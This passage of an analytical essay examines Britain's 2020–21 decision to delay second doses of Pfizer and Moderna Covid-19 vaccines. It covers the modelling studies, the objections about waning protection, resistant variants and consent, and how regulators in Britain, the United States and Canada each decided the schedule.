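When first-dose efficacy was assumed to fall by 5% a week from the seventh week, a 12-week delay for Pfizer's vaccine prevented 0.26 extra deaths per 10,000, about a third fewer than under the earlier assumption. Hospital admissions fell most with a nine-week delay, which corresponds to the British interval of 12 weeks between doses. Delay no longer reduced infections and could even increase them, but it still reduced deaths because old and ill people got their first doses sooner. With Moderna's vaccine, delay reduced infections as well, but this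 difference depends on estimates of first-dose protection that were uncertain for both vaccines.

Campaign speed mattered more in *Public health impact of delaying second dose of BNT162b2 or mRNA-1273* (Romero-Brufau, Chopra and colleagues, 2021). The model simulated 100,000 people in an American county for 180 days, vaccinated the oldest first, and held the protection from one dose constant. The table gives the simulated deaths per 100,000 people.

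| Efficacy of one dose | Doses per day, as a share of the population | Deaths, standard schedule | Deaths, delayed second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 226 | 179 |
| 80% | 0.3% | 233 | 207 |
| 70% | 0.3% | 235 | 236 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 442 | 402 |
| 80% | 1% | 50 | 85 |

The researchers averaged only ten runs per scenario, so small differences mean little. They simulated the case of 80% efficacy and 0.3% a day twice, and got 233 versus 207 deaths the first time and 241 versus 204 the second.

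The reversal in the last row is too large to be chance. At 1% of the population a day, clinics can offer everyone a first dose in just over three months, so few people wait long, and delaying second doses mostly leaves people with less protection than they could have had. Someone with 80% protection from one dose keeps a fifth of their original risk, four times as much as someone with 95% protection from two. Two million doses a week in Britain would be about 0.4% of the population a day, nearer to the speed at which delay helped, but the researchers could say only that the switch came between 0.3% and 1%.

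They also tested a compromise in which over-65s got both doses on time and only younger people waited for their second. At 80% efficacy, it led to 394 deaths at the slowest vaccination speed, 222 at the middle one and 55 at the fastest. It was always close to the best plan, whereas delaying everyone's second dose was by far the worst when vaccination was fast. This made the compromise an attractive hedge for a government unsure how much vaccine would arrive.

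Matrajt, Eaton and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines*, seemed to reach a less favourable conclusion for Britain, where the virus was spreading fast. They modelled Washington State for six months, again assuming that protection did not wane, and used a computer search to find the allocation with the fewest deaths. They concluded that when transmission was moderate or high, older adults should get two doses first, which could prevent up to 41% more deaths than giving all adults a single dose.

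The JCVI, however, planned to give single doses to the oldest first rather than spread them evenly across adults of all ages. Matrajt and colleagues found that giving older adults a single dose was the best plan when one dose was 72% effective and there was enough vaccine to give one dose to at most a fifth of the population. In one such case, with each infected person infecting 1.5 others and enough vaccine for a tenth of the population, this plan prevented 41% of deaths, compared with 29% for two doses each, oldest first. These conditions are the closest in the study to Britain's in December 2020, and under them the study supports the JCVI's plan.

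### How waning could reverse the answer

The annex's calculation left out waning, so its conclusion that there was "strong evidence" for delaying the second dose assumed that protection from the first would not wane in the meantime. The JCVI had said in November that it most needed to know how long protection lasted.

Among people at equal risk, two doses for fewer people would be better than one dose for many only if protection from the first dose faded very fast. One dose of Pfizer's vaccine would have to average less than 47.5% efficacy over the nine extra weeks of the British interval. If efficacy started at 89% in week 3 and fell steadily, it would have to reach about 6% by week 12. Moghadas and colleagues tested a much slower decline.

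When two people's risks differ greatly, a small decline in the first dose's protection is enough to favor giving the higher-risk person a second dose. The table uses Hill and Keeling's risk figures to show when a second dose for someone over 80 prevents more deaths than a first dose for someone younger.

| Age of the person who would otherwise get a first dose | How many times higher the over-80s' risk is | Second dose for the over-80 is better if relative efficacy is below |
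|---|---|---|
| 75–79 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 70–74 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 65–69 | 10.3 | 91% |
| 60–64 | 16.0 | 94% |

If protection in the over-80s fell from 89% to 80%, relative efficacy would drop from 94% to 84%, and their second doses should come before first doses for people in their early seventies. The 89% was based on so few cases that nobody could have ruled out a difference of that size in January 2021. Weaker protection in the very old from the start would have the same effect as waning. There was therefore good evidence for delaying everyone's second dose by some weeks, but little for making the oldest wait the full 12.

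Harnden and his colleagues saw no immunological reason for protection from a single dose of Pfizer's vaccine to fade faster than protection from AstraZeneca's, because all the vaccines make the body's own cells produce the virus's spike protein. By July 2021, according to Hill and Keeling, Public Health England's estimates of protection against death from Alpha implied a relative efficacy of 71–84% for Pfizer's vaccine. In their model, that points to a delay between doses of roughly 6 to 11 weeks for the first four groups, which is shorter than 12 weeks but much longer than 3.

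Because the trials had recorded almost no deaths from Covid-19, the modellers used efficacy against illness to estimate deaths. Hill and Keeling noted that a government more concerned with hospital admissions or years of life lost would probably favour prioritising first doses for longer, because those risks rise less steeply with age than the risk of death.

Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues found 15 modelling studies of the interval between doses. Most favoured delaying the second dose, and several identified relative efficacy as the deciding factor. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Romero-Brufau, Matrajt and Ferreira and their colleagues all assumed that one-dose protection stayed constant throughout the simulation, so their results cannot show whether that assumption holds. Moghadas and colleagues, who did vary one-dose protection, called for studies that would follow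 people for several weeks after a first dose.

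## The experts' objections and the replies to them

The case for a 12-week gap depended on one dose of Pfizer's vaccine protecting people through weeks that its trial had not covered. Within days of the British announcement, the manufacturers, several virologists and many doctors objected. Some thought the JCVI had misjudged the vaccine or the virus, while others thought it might be right but should not act before someone had checked.

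### Keeping to the tested schedule

Pfizer and BioNTech responded that they had not evaluated their vaccine on other schedules and had no data showing that protection lasted beyond 21 days, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccination* (2021). The European Medicines Agency, the EU's regulator, accepted a gap of up to 42 days between doses and would count anything longer as off-label, meaning outside the terms of the authorisation.

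John Robertson, a professor of surgery at the University of Nottingham, and four colleagues made the fullest case against the delay in *Covid-19 vaccines* (The BMJ, 2021). They accepted a longer gap for AstraZeneca's vaccine if supply required it, because researchers had earlier data on vaccines of that type, but they objected to the plan for Pfizer's. No mRNA vaccine had entered a late-stage human trial before 2020, and enzymes break mRNA down quickly, so nobody knew how long one injection would keep stimulating the immune system. In animals given mRNA vaccines against the virus, signs of neutralising antibody production fell markedly about 28 days after the first injection, and a second injection strongly boosted the response. Britain proposed to make people at high risk wait up to 84 days for their second injection.

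John Moore, an immunologist at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, pointed out in *How do you take your vaccine—one lump or two?* (2021) that about half of the people who had one dose of Pfizer's vaccine had no detectable neutralising antibodies. In adults aged 18 to 55, the average level rose 25-fold, from 14.4 after the first dose to 360.9 after the second. Like the FDA, he expected the weaker response after one dose to wear off sooner.

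On 20 January, Robertson and three of his co-authors, joined by the statistician Sheila Bird, added newer evidence in The BMJ's *Revisiting the UK's strategy for delaying the second dose* (2021). In a study of 34 people given Moderna's vaccine, which contains more than three times as much mRNA as Pfizer's, everyone's antibodies had fallen to very low levels by day 28. Israeli officials had also just estimated from data on 200,000 people over 60 that one Pfizer dose was 33% effective.

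The antibody measurements were a poorer guide to protection than they looked. One dose of Pfizer's vaccine already seemed to prevent most illness in the third week of the trial, when about half of those vaccinated would have had no detectable neutralising antibodies. Either very low levels were enough or other parts of the immune system were providing much of the protection. A low reading on day 28 therefore did not mean that protection had gone, but it could not show that protection would last to day 84. The Israeli figure was more worrying because it was based on infections in older people, but it came from an official statement. A study in The Lancet soon put protection after one dose at about 85%, according to an article defending the delay in Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

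Andrew Pollard, who led the Oxford vaccine trials, told The BMJ that the biology was "straightforward" and would be the same as for all vaccines. The immune system remembers the first dose and responds whether the next one comes after three weeks or three months. With the human papillomavirus vaccine, girls respond better to doses a year apart than a month apart. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, said in Gavi's *Delaying the second COVID vaccine dose* that when patients miss an injection, doctors usually finish the course and don't restart it. These were good reasons to expect a late second dose to work, and Scientific American reported that British researchers soon measured antibody levels more than three times as high in over-80s who had waited. There was less reason to expect good protection during the wait. Hunter thought protection would "almost certainly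 last the 12 weeks", but his evidence came from people who had recovered from infection.

Robertson and his colleagues also objected that a hypothesis they attributed to the JCVI, that 50–60% protection for everyone is better than 95% for half as many people, was an assumption. With those percentages it is true, at least for people at equal risk, because twice 50% is more than 95%. The assumption was that the 50–60% protection would last for 12 weeks. They were right that a large enough fall in protection between day 21 and day 84 would make the tested schedule better, but they didn't say how large. On the modellers' figures, a modest fall could have been enough for the over-80s, though not for people at equal risk.

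Moore suggested that Britain could instead halve the amount of vaccine in each of the two injections. Extrapolating from early trials, he expected this to cut antibody levels two- to threefold, a much smaller loss than from skipping the second injection. This plan would also have departed from the tested regimen, and he agreed with the FDA's decision to reject it for the United States. But he preferred it to a long delay, so he did not consider all departures equally risky.

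### Half-protected people and resistant variants

Paul Bieniasz, a virologist at Rockefeller University, tweeted on New Year's Day that if he wanted to create a vaccine-resistant virus, he would vaccinate millions of people and delay their second dose, according to Science's *Could Too Much Time Between Doses Drive the Coronavirus To Outwit Vaccines?* (2021).

Viruses make errors as they copy themselves, and a few of these mutations help them evade antibodies. Such a mutant has no advantage in a person with no antibodies, and few mutants appear in a well-protected person because the virus hardly multiplies. In a person with some antibodies but not enough, the virus may have room to multiply while the antibodies kill off the versions they recognise. Bieniasz feared that delaying second doses would create a large pool of such people during a huge epidemic. Florian Krammer, a virologist at the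 Icahn School of Medicine in New York, had a narrower worry, that everyone would get one dose and none would be left for a timely second.

Some evidence supported the concern about resistance. Doctors had described a man with a weakened immune system in whom the virus mutated unusually fast during a long infection. A variant first found in South Africa carried a mutation that made antibodies from some recovered patients at least ten times less effective. Later in 2021, Queen Mary University of London's *Prior SARS-CoV-2 infection rescues B and T cell responses to variants* found that one Pfizer dose produced weaker immune responses to Alpha and to the South African variant in people who had never had Covid-19 than in those who had. When The BMJ asked Britain's health department about resistance, a spokesperson talked about protecting vulnerable people and did not address the concern directly.

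Evolutionary biologists answered this objection. Andrew Read of Pennsylvania State University thought that partly protecting a large group "has got to be better" than fully protecting only half of it. Others mentioned that polio and measles vaccines still work after decades, although the poliovirus mutates much faster than the coronavirus. The comparison with measles was weak, because the measles vaccine contains a whole live virus and provokes antibodies against many parts of it, whereas most Covid-19 vaccines train the body against the spike protein alone.

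Cobey, Larremore and colleagues gave the most developed reply in *Concerns about SARS-CoV-2 evolution should not hold back efforts to expand vaccination* (2021). Every infection gives the virus a chance to mutate. If giving some vaccine to more people reduces infections, it also reduces the supply of new variants, provided the vaccine gives at least some protection against them. They saw little evidence that antibodies select efficiently for resistant virus during a typical infection, so they expected the fall in infections to matter more than any extra evolution of the virus in partially protected people.

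Saad-Roy, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiological and evolutionary considerations of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dosing regimes*, were less sure. They simulated an epidemic over five years and varied the interval between doses, up to the extreme of giving no second dose. In the pessimistic version, protection from one dose lasted three months on average, after which people were 90% as susceptible to infection as if they had never been vaccinated. Delaying or omitting the second dose reduced the first wave in every version. In the pessimistic version, however, omitting it led to a build-up of partly protected people and then an earlier second wave.

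To estimate how quickly the virus would adapt, the researchers counted infections in people whose immunity had waned and gave each group a weight. In one scenario, an infection after a faded single dose counted 20 times as much as one after two doses or natural infection. With such weights and weak one-dose immunity, a one-dose policy could speed up adaptation substantially, but the weights were unmeasured assumptions. The researchers also found that a second dose reduced the danger even when it came later than recommended. Their worst case was therefore a one-dose policy, which Britain had not adopted, though it could have happened if supplies had failed or people had not returned for their second dose.

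Geoffroy, Traulsen and Uecker (2022), in *Vaccination strategies when vaccines are scarce*, isolated the number on which the two sides disagreed. In their model, the risk that a resistant mutant appears is proportional to

U + r × H

where U is the number of infections in unvaccinated people, H is the number in people with one dose, and r is how many times likelier a resistant mutant is to arise in the second kind of patient than in the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short interval leads to 1,000 infections in unvaccinated people and 20 in people with one dose, and that delay changes these to 800 and 60. Delay cuts total infections from 1,020 to 860. If r is 1, it cuts the risk of resistance by the same proportion. If r is 10, the risk rises from 1,200 to 1,400. The two plans are equally risky when r is 5.

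Geoffroy and colleagues had no estimate of r, so they tried 0.1, 1 and 10, comparing gaps of 20 and 100 days between doses. With r at 10, a delay reduced both infections and the risk of resistance only if one dose was extremely good at preventing infection. If one dose merely made infected people less contagious, a delay could reduce infections while increasing the risk of resistance. The model leaves out deaths, which were Britain's main concern, and the spread of a mutant once it has appeared. Still, it shows how Bieniasz and Cobey could both reason correctly from different beliefs about r and reach opposite conclusions.

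### Where Alpha, Delta and Omicron came from

*Local Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Lineage B.1.1.7, Brazil, December 2020* reports that researchers first detected Alpha in south-east England in late September 2020. That was more than two months before Britain vaccinated anyone outside a trial and three months before it changed its schedule. *Resurgence of SARS-CoV-2 Delta after Omicron variant superinfection* reports that Delta emerged in India in late 2020 and that Omicron emerged in September 2021. Scientists first identified Omicron in South Africa, but a variant may not have arisen where it was first detected.

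The British policy therefore cannot have caused Alpha or Delta, and there is no evidence that it caused Omicron. Nobody knows for certain how the variants arose. Scientists have proposed that they developed during long spread among untested people, in animals, or during chronic infections (*Accelerated SARS-CoV-2 intrahost evolution leading to distinct genotypes during chronic infection*). In one kidney transplant patient taking immunosuppressants, a long infection produced mutations like those in several variants, and the resulting virus could evade antibodies (*Within-host evolution of SARS-CoV-2 in an immunosuppressed COVID-19 patient*). Partial immunity may have mattered there, as Bieniasz's theory predicts, but the patient failed to clear the virus for a long time, whereas a healthy person waiting for a second dose would usually clear it much sooner.

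Studies of the virus inside vaccinated people have had mixed results. Gu, Quadeer and colleagues (2023), in *Within-host genetic diversity of SARS-CoV-2 lineages in unvaccinated and vaccinated individuals*, examined samples from 2,820 people in Hong Kong. Delta infections after two Pfizer doses contained more mutations than those in unvaccinated people, but vaccination did not increase mutations that alter the virus's proteins, and it did not change the direction of selection. A study from India, however, found signs of stronger selection in vaccinated people, according to *Is SARS-CoV-2 facing constraints in its adaptive evolution?* Gu and colleagues compared people with no doses, two or three, so their results bear only indirectly on the partly vaccinated people who worried Bieniasz. A New Jersey study included partly vaccinated health workers and found no dominant type of virus among them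 and their fully vaccinated colleagues (*Postvaccination SARS-COV-2 among Health Care Workers in New Jersey*), but it had only 68 virus genomes.

The critics were right that the virus could evolve to evade the vaccines, as Omicron later did, and the comparisons with polio and measles were too reassuring. The evidence that delaying second doses would help it do so is much weaker. But r still has not been measured, and one country's experience can't show that the delay was safe, because a rare event may not happen even when a policy makes it more likely.

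### Consent, trust and second appointments

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, called the decision "unreasonable and totally unfair" to patients who already had a date for their second dose. Many of them were old, and some probably had impaired memory or understanding. Independent SAGE (2021), a group of scientists who advised the public separately from the government's advisers, pointed out that patients had agreed to the first injection on the basis that the second would follow within three weeks. On this argument, the state had changed the terms after patients had done their part, and the number of lives saved doesn't remove that wrong. Moore made a related point about fairness, that the state was asking people to give up some of their own protection for strangers.

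GPs also raised practical objections. Richard Vautrey, who chaired the BMA's committee of GPs, estimated that five staff would need about a week to contact 2,000 elderly or vulnerable patients. GPs told The BMJ that they could not say what the change meant for the consent patients had already given.

The government later said that people with second-dose appointments could keep them. This largely answered the objection about consent, because anyone vaccinated after the announcement could learn of the new interval beforehand from an updated leaflet. Keeping the appointments used some doses that could have been first doses for other people, but only for the limited number of people vaccinated in December. Independent SAGE had proposed leaving each case to the patient and the doctor, while recognising that a second dose given at that point would not be available to someone else. The government's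 concession came too late to prevent the disruption to practices.

Another objection was that delaying second doses could weaken trust in the vaccine. Some people would catch Covid-19 while waiting, and others might conclude that the vaccine didn't work. Public disagreement with Britain's policy from Anthony Fauci, the best-known American infectious disease official, could add to the doubts. The British Society for Immunology warned in its *BSI statement on COVID-19 vaccine dosing schedules* that with a longer gap, more people might not return for their second dose. Hunter, who defended the policy, accepted that this was a concern.

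The harm from missed second doses would have depended on how fast protection from the first dose faded. If one person in ten failed to return and one dose kept giving 89% protection, average protection across the group would fall only from 95% to 94.4%. If single-dose protection eventually fell to 40%, the average would be 89.5%, and the people who had not returned would be at much greater risk than the rest.

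Britain ran no controlled test of whether the delay reduced return rates. Nearly everyone moved to the longer interval at the same time, and people's willingness to return also depended on the state of the epidemic, publicity and news about side effects. National uptake figures therefore can't show how many people would have returned if the interval had stayed at three weeks. The patients who kept their early appointments are a poor comparison group because they were older than most later recipients and had been among the first to accept the vaccine.

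### Support with conditions

The British Society for Immunology, which represents scientists and doctors who study the immune system, said on 4 January that it would have preferred the tested schedules but accepted the reasons for changing them. It thought that most immunologists would expect an extra eight weeks to do no harm to the eventual response. It also asked the government for four things:

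- monitoring of immune responses, with rapid changes to the schedule if the results called for them
- a public campaign that listened to people's questions as well as giving information
- a clear message that everyone still needed two doses
- immediate publication of all the evidence behind the JCVI's decisions.

Independent SAGE called the decision to delay second doses "finely balanced". It considered the scientific, ethical and organisational objections valid, along with the worry about public confidence, and would have kept the three-week interval in normal circumstances. It endorsed the delay because the new variant was spreading out of control and hospitals were struggling. It rejected the claim that the delay broke the terms of the MHRA's authorisation, which set only a minimum of 21 days. As conditions, it wanted tighter restrictions, including online teaching in all schools and universities,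 partly because resistant variants were more likely to spread if infections stayed high. It also wanted openness about vaccine supply, close tracking of new variants, and randomised trials of different intervals.

The Academy of Medical Sciences and several medical royal colleges also supported the delay. Doctors were divided over the BMA's criticism. Peter English, a former chair of the BMA's public health committee, later judged the delay "highly effective" in a comment published in Health Desk's *Public health impact of delaying the second dose*.

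### Who had to prove what

Some of these disagreements were about checkable facts. The Chief Medical Officers said that vaccine was in short supply, but according to Robertson and his colleagues, the manufacturers disputed this. A published delivery schedule would have largely settled the question. It would have taken longer to find out how well one dose protects in week 8 and how many people return after 12 weeks, but these were also questions of fact.

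Robertson's group and the British Society for Immunology both knew that no trial had tested Pfizer's vaccine with doses 12 weeks apart. Both preferred the tested schedule and wanted the JCVI's evidence made public. But Robertson's group wanted second doses to continue at 21 days until independent scientists had reviewed the data, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a change. The Society said officials had to weigh the risks of acting against "risks of actions not taken". Stephen Evans, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, went further and said that real decisions never stay exactly within the limits of a trial.

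In a shortage, keeping to the tested schedule means that other people on the priority list wait with no vaccine at all. The Pfizer trial's placebo group also went without the vaccine, and did much worse than the vaccinated group. This is a strong reason not to treat the tested schedule as a safe default, even though it looks cautious if one considers only the people who receive the vaccine. The critics still had a good argument for openness, because the government could publish its data and modelling without delaying any injections. On 20 January Robertson's group was still complaining of "undisclosed modelling".

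Bird proposed a way to get the missing evidence while the programme went ahead. Computers would randomly assign a minority of patients to have their second dose after three weeks, and researchers would use health records to see who later caught Covid-19. She first suggested a quarter of recipients. A version in the statistics magazine Significance proposed a third of the 1.8 million people who might have a first dose of Pfizer's vaccine between 25 January and 14 February. Researchers would compare the two groups' infections in weeks 5 and 6 after the first dose, and again in weeks 7 to 9. The earliest results could have come in March, before anyone in the study had waited 12 weeks.

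About 600,000 people would have had their second dose early, and as many others would have waited longer for a first. That was a real drawback during a deadly wave, but a smaller study would have delayed fewer first doses and still produced some evidence on the disputed weeks. The government did not adopt the proposal, so researchers had to estimate protection without randomisation, by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in health records.

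## Who could change the schedule in Britain, the United States and Canada

The scientists who argued over delaying second doses had no power to order or prevent the delay. In each country, one body set the legal terms for using a vaccine, another advised on the schedule, and governments decided what clinics would do.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the terms of authorisation | MHRA | FDA | Health Canada |
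| Advises on the schedule | JCVI | Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC | NACI |
| Decides what clinics do | Health ministers of the four nations | States, within the federal terms | Provinces and territories |
| Longest gap accepted by March 2021 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks, if an earlier date was not feasible | 4 months |

### Britain

The JCVI discussed a longer gap between doses on 29 November 2020, before Britain had authorised any vaccine. According to minutes quoted in Whitty (2024), members thought that one dose of Pfizer's vaccine was highly effective and that giving it to more people would do more for public health. But nobody could guarantee when later batches would arrive, and the committee put off the decision.

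The next day they settled on two doses 28 days apart, citing the state of the epidemic and the "potential legal implication" of recommending a schedule outside the terms they expected from the MHRA. They agreed to reconsider the schedule once they had the MHRA's final wording, or if the epidemic changed substantially.

The law would not normally have prevented a change to the schedule, because health workers often give fully approved vaccines off-label. But this vaccine had only an emergency authorisation, and the MHRA's *Vaccine BNT162b2* (2020) made following the instructions for use a condition of that authorisation. Supplying the vaccine for any other use was unauthorised, although a doctor could depart from the instructions for an individual patient with special needs. A mass programme relies instead on patient group directives, which are standing orders that let nurses and other staff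 vaccinate people without individual prescriptions. Lim (2024) explained in *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that these directives could not cover off-label use of a vaccine authorised in this way. If the JCVI had recommended a 12-week interval between doses in November, vaccination centres could not have followed its advice.

On 21 December, officials from the health department and the prime minister's office separately asked Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, about giving first doses priority. He replied that he was already working on it, because the more transmissible Alpha variant was "a material change that warrants looking again". In a letter the next day, since published by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, he and Antonia Williams, a senior health department official, asked June Raine, the head of the MHRA, whether the second dose could be given later, "potentially 3-4 months"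 after the first. They did not wait the further two to three weeks that laboratories needed to finish testing the vaccine against Alpha, because most scientists thought a large loss of protection was unlikely.

The JCVI met on the same day, 22 December. The Oxford team presented its single-dose estimates for AstraZeneca's vaccine, and officials gave the figure for Pfizer's orally, as Public Health England (2021) later recorded. Members then agreed on the 12-week limit. The question was evidently still open among scientists outside the JCVI. A day later, Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, told MPs that changing the schedule would require much more analysis of the trial data, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2021).

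The MHRA took another week, and witnesses disagree about how much it changed. Whitty wrote that its terms for Pfizer's vaccine had always set a minimum gap of 21 days between doses. Lim wrote that they had originally allowed only a three-week gap. He had told MPs in January 2021 that the MHRA loosened its terms after the European Medicines Agency approved the vaccine with a minimum gap and no maximum. The British terms allowed the MHRA to adjust them in response to other regulators' approvals. Lim's account fits the other evidence better, since Van-Tam is unlikely to have asked the MHRA for a longer gap if its terms already allowed one. However, the European agency read its own wording more strictly than Lim did, and treated gaps of more than 42 days as off-label.

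Pfizer and BioNTech agreed to the new wording, according to Lim, although Whitty recalled that Pfizer would not endorse the new schedule. Both accounts can be true, because the MHRA's minimum of "at least 21 days" still covered the schedule the companies had tested, and the 12-week maximum came from the JCVI. The chief medical officers chose a date near that maximum. None of the three had to certify that one dose of Pfizer's vaccine protected people for 12 weeks, which the data could not have supported.

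The policy was so controversial that the chief medical officers wrote to the whole medical profession on 31 December to defend it. They argued that for every 1,000 people who had a second dose in January, another 1,000 would miss a first dose that would probably take them from no protection to at least 70%. About 30 million people in the priority groups had not yet had any vaccine.

Ministers had the final say but rarely overruled the experts. Lord Bethell, a health minister, agreed to the longer gap, and the health secretary accepted all 28 pieces of Covid-19 vaccine advice that the JCVI issued up to June 2022.

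Van-Tam connected the three bodies. He attended JCVI meetings as an observer who could raise points, wrote to the MHRA, briefed ministers and told Pfizer about the new terms on 29 December. In *Third Witness Statement of Professor Sir Jonathan Nguyen-Van-Tam* (2024), he stressed that he had no influence over the MHRA's decisions. His involvement at every stage helps explain how three bodies reached compatible answers in about a week, but it also means they were not fully independent checks on one another. On 29 December he listed six reasons for the change, including clearer supply forecasts, AstraZeneca's results, the modelling and a simpler task for the NHS. For Pfizer's vaccine, he argued only from first principles that there was "no good reason to believe this will be detrimental".

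The weak point was openness, because the JCVI could set aside a manufacturer's schedule but needed the manufacturer's permission to show the public its evidence. On 13 January, MPs asked Lim why the data behind the AstraZeneca estimate were unpublished, and he answered that the JCVI had seen them under a non-disclosure agreement. One MP, Graham Stringer, asked whether the JCVI had asked the companies to publish. Lim replied that it had asked when they would publish, but had not asked them to.

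### The United States

Americans began receiving Pfizer's vaccine on 14 December 2020, so the earliest second doses were due on 4 January. By then, several people outside the regulator wanted to stretch the supply. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, had been promoting "first doses first" for weeks. On 3 January Robert Wachter and Ashish Jha, two prominent doctors, argued in The Washington Post for delaying second doses because the campaign was slow and a more contagious variant was coming. The same day, Moncef Slaoui, the scientific head of the federal vaccine programme, raised the idea of half doses of Moderna's vaccine.

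The next day the FDA rejected single doses, longer gaps, smaller doses and mixed vaccines in one statement. Besides its reading of the trial data, it argued that people might wrongly believe they were fully protected and take more risks, and that changes without good evidence could undermine the vaccination campaign. Both worries were reasonable, but the FDA offered no evidence for either. People can also overestimate their protection during a three-week gap, so a longer gap would prolong an existing problem.

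The FDA "strongly" recommended its schedules "until vaccine manufacturers have data and science supporting a change". This was phrased as advice, but clinics had little choice. The emergency authorisation for Pfizer's vaccine specified 21 days between doses, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaccinators had to follow the authorisation's terms, and clinics had also signed agreements with the CDC, the federal public health agency, to do so, so a state governor who preferred the British plan could not simply adopt it.

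The FDA did not estimate how many people would fall ill or die under each plan, a comparison that British and Canadian advisers both relied on. A medicines regulator normally judges whether a product works as its maker describes, using the maker's own evidence, and the FDA seems to have treated the gap between doses as that kind of question. The JCVI treated it mainly as a question of how to share a scarce supply.

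Other authorities took positions between the two. In early January, vaccine advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended three to four weeks between doses of Pfizer's vaccine, but allowed up to six weeks in countries with exceptional shortages and outbreaks. On 21 January, the CDC accepted six weeks for patients who could not be vaccinated on time. The six-week limit came from the trials, in which most second doses were given 19 to 42 days after the first, according to NACI. The evidence for it was limited, because nearly all of Pfizer's volunteers had their second dose at about three weeks. Six weeks was the longest gap the trial had allowed, and nobody had found that protection fell after that.

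American advocates of first-doses-first kept pressing for it. On 31 January Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had advised President Biden's transition team, urged the government to give as many over-65s as possible one dose before Alpha caused a new wave. In March Fauci still opposed a change, partly because he feared that a new message would discourage people who already distrusted the vaccine. The FDA did not change the schedule.

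### Canada

In Canada the provinces run vaccination, and some acted before the national committee. Quebec delayed second doses by at least three months almost from the start of its programme, according to NACI. Ontario first followed the manufacturers' schedules, then moved most people to a gap of 35 to 42 days when deliveries faltered in late January, according to *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and mRNA-1273 covid-19 vaccines against symptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infection*. It kept the original gap for Indigenous people and for older adults in communal homes.

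In February the Public Health Agency of Canada told NACI that shortages meant provinces needed gaps longer than six weeks, and asked what length it would recommend. The agency had therefore largely decided to extend the gap before it asked. NACI met several times that month and approved the four-month limit on 1 March by a majority vote. It had also consulted a public health ethics group in December and January. British Columbia announced a four-month gap days before NACI published its advice, and Newfoundland and Labrador did so hours before, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

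NACI had much more evidence than the JCVI had in December, because Britain and Quebec had been delaying second doses for weeks. Studies generally found that one mRNA dose was 70–80% effective, in some studies for up to two months. For the third and fourth months, NACI relied on a government model and on experience with other vaccines, which the JCVI had also used for weeks 4 to 12.

The modellers compared gaps of 12 to 24 weeks with a gap of 6 weeks. Assuming that one dose was 85% effective against death and that protection faded by 1% a week, they found that all the longer gaps prevented deaths. Even a 24-week gap prevented deaths if protection faded by 4% a week. At 8% a week, the 24-week gap did not, but the 12-week and 16-week gaps did. Every longer gap increased deaths if one dose was less than 65% effective against death, unless the next wave was more severe than the modellers expected.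 NACI's limit of four months therefore left a good margin for error if the early British estimates of protection against death were roughly right.

The expected gain was modest. The national agency and its partners estimated that delaying second doses would cut symptomatic cases by 12.1–18.9% and deaths by 7.5–9.7% over 12 months, according to *Understanding the COVID-19 Vaccine Policy Terrain in Ontario Canada*.

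Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, was the most prominent opponent of the delay. An opinion column in the Red Deer Advocate reported that she knew of no data on efficacy more than two months after a first dose and called the policy a "population level experiment". She also told CTV News that research did not support the delay for older people. Pfizer Canada's president, Cole Pinnow, objected that the advice went against the company's guidance. According to the column, NACI had not consulted Pfizer.

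Nemer was right that nobody had four months of data, and NACI admitted this. The evidence on older people was mixed. In one small British study, 8 of 15 people over 80 reached the threshold for neutralising antibodies three weeks after a first dose, compared with all 8 younger people. But a large study by Public Health England had found one dose about 80% effective against hospital admission in people over 80. NACI gave more weight to hospital admissions, which was sensible because nobody knew what antibody level was enough for protection. In April it told provinces that they could shorten the gap for particular groups, and that four months was a limit and not a target.

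### Why the countries chose differently

Legal differences explain part of why the three countries acted differently. Marc Berthiaume of Health Canada, the regulator, told MPs that its talks with Pfizer covered approval, data and safety, and that how provinces gave the doses was a separate matter, according to the parliamentary debates published on openparliament.ca. NACI's advice was therefore enough for the provinces to act. In Britain and the United States, the schedule was part of the emergency authorisation, so advisers depended on the regulator. But the MHRA and the FDA could both rewrite their own terms, so the law cannot explain why the MHRA agreed and the FDA refused. The FDA did change a vaccine's terms during a shortage in August 2022, when it cut the mpox dose to a fifth, relying on a 2015 trial that had measured immune responses to the smaller dose.

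Experience with off-label schedules also explains less than it seems to. The JCVI and NACI were used to departing from manufacturers' instructions, which made a longer gap easier for them to imagine. But the American committee, ACIP, had also gone beyond vaccine labels when it recommended whooping cough vaccination in every pregnancy in 2012. Americans also knew what Canada was doing, since a CDC official was a liaison member of NACI. And despite its experience, the JCVI had chosen a 28-day gap in November.

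The JCVI's change of mind is the best evidence that circumstances mattered. The committee had the same members and much the same view of the vaccine on 30 November as on 22 December, but the epidemic had changed, and new regulatory wording followed soon after. The committee had said that these two developments would make it reconsider. Supply mattered at least as much in Canada, which expected only 6 million mRNA doses in the first quarter of 2021 for a population of about 38 million. When the opposition's health critic asked NACI's chair, Caroline Quach-Thanh, whether she would have made the recommendation with more vaccine, she replied, "Of course not." India and Malaysia also lengthened the gap between doses, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*.

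The American shortage was less obvious at first. By 4 January clinics had given fewer than 5 million of the roughly 15 million doses delivered to them, by the CDC's count. This weakens the case for delaying second doses, but only partly, because second doses use up appointments as well as vaccine. By early April the country was giving about 3 million doses a day, close to 1% of the population. Romero-Brufau and colleagues had found that delay increased deaths at that rate, so the American schedule became easier to defend during the spring. But the FDA had not defended it on those grounds. The agency did not discuss in its statement whether the country had enough vaccine, and it kept to the schedule in February, when vaccine was scarce and Alpha was spreading.

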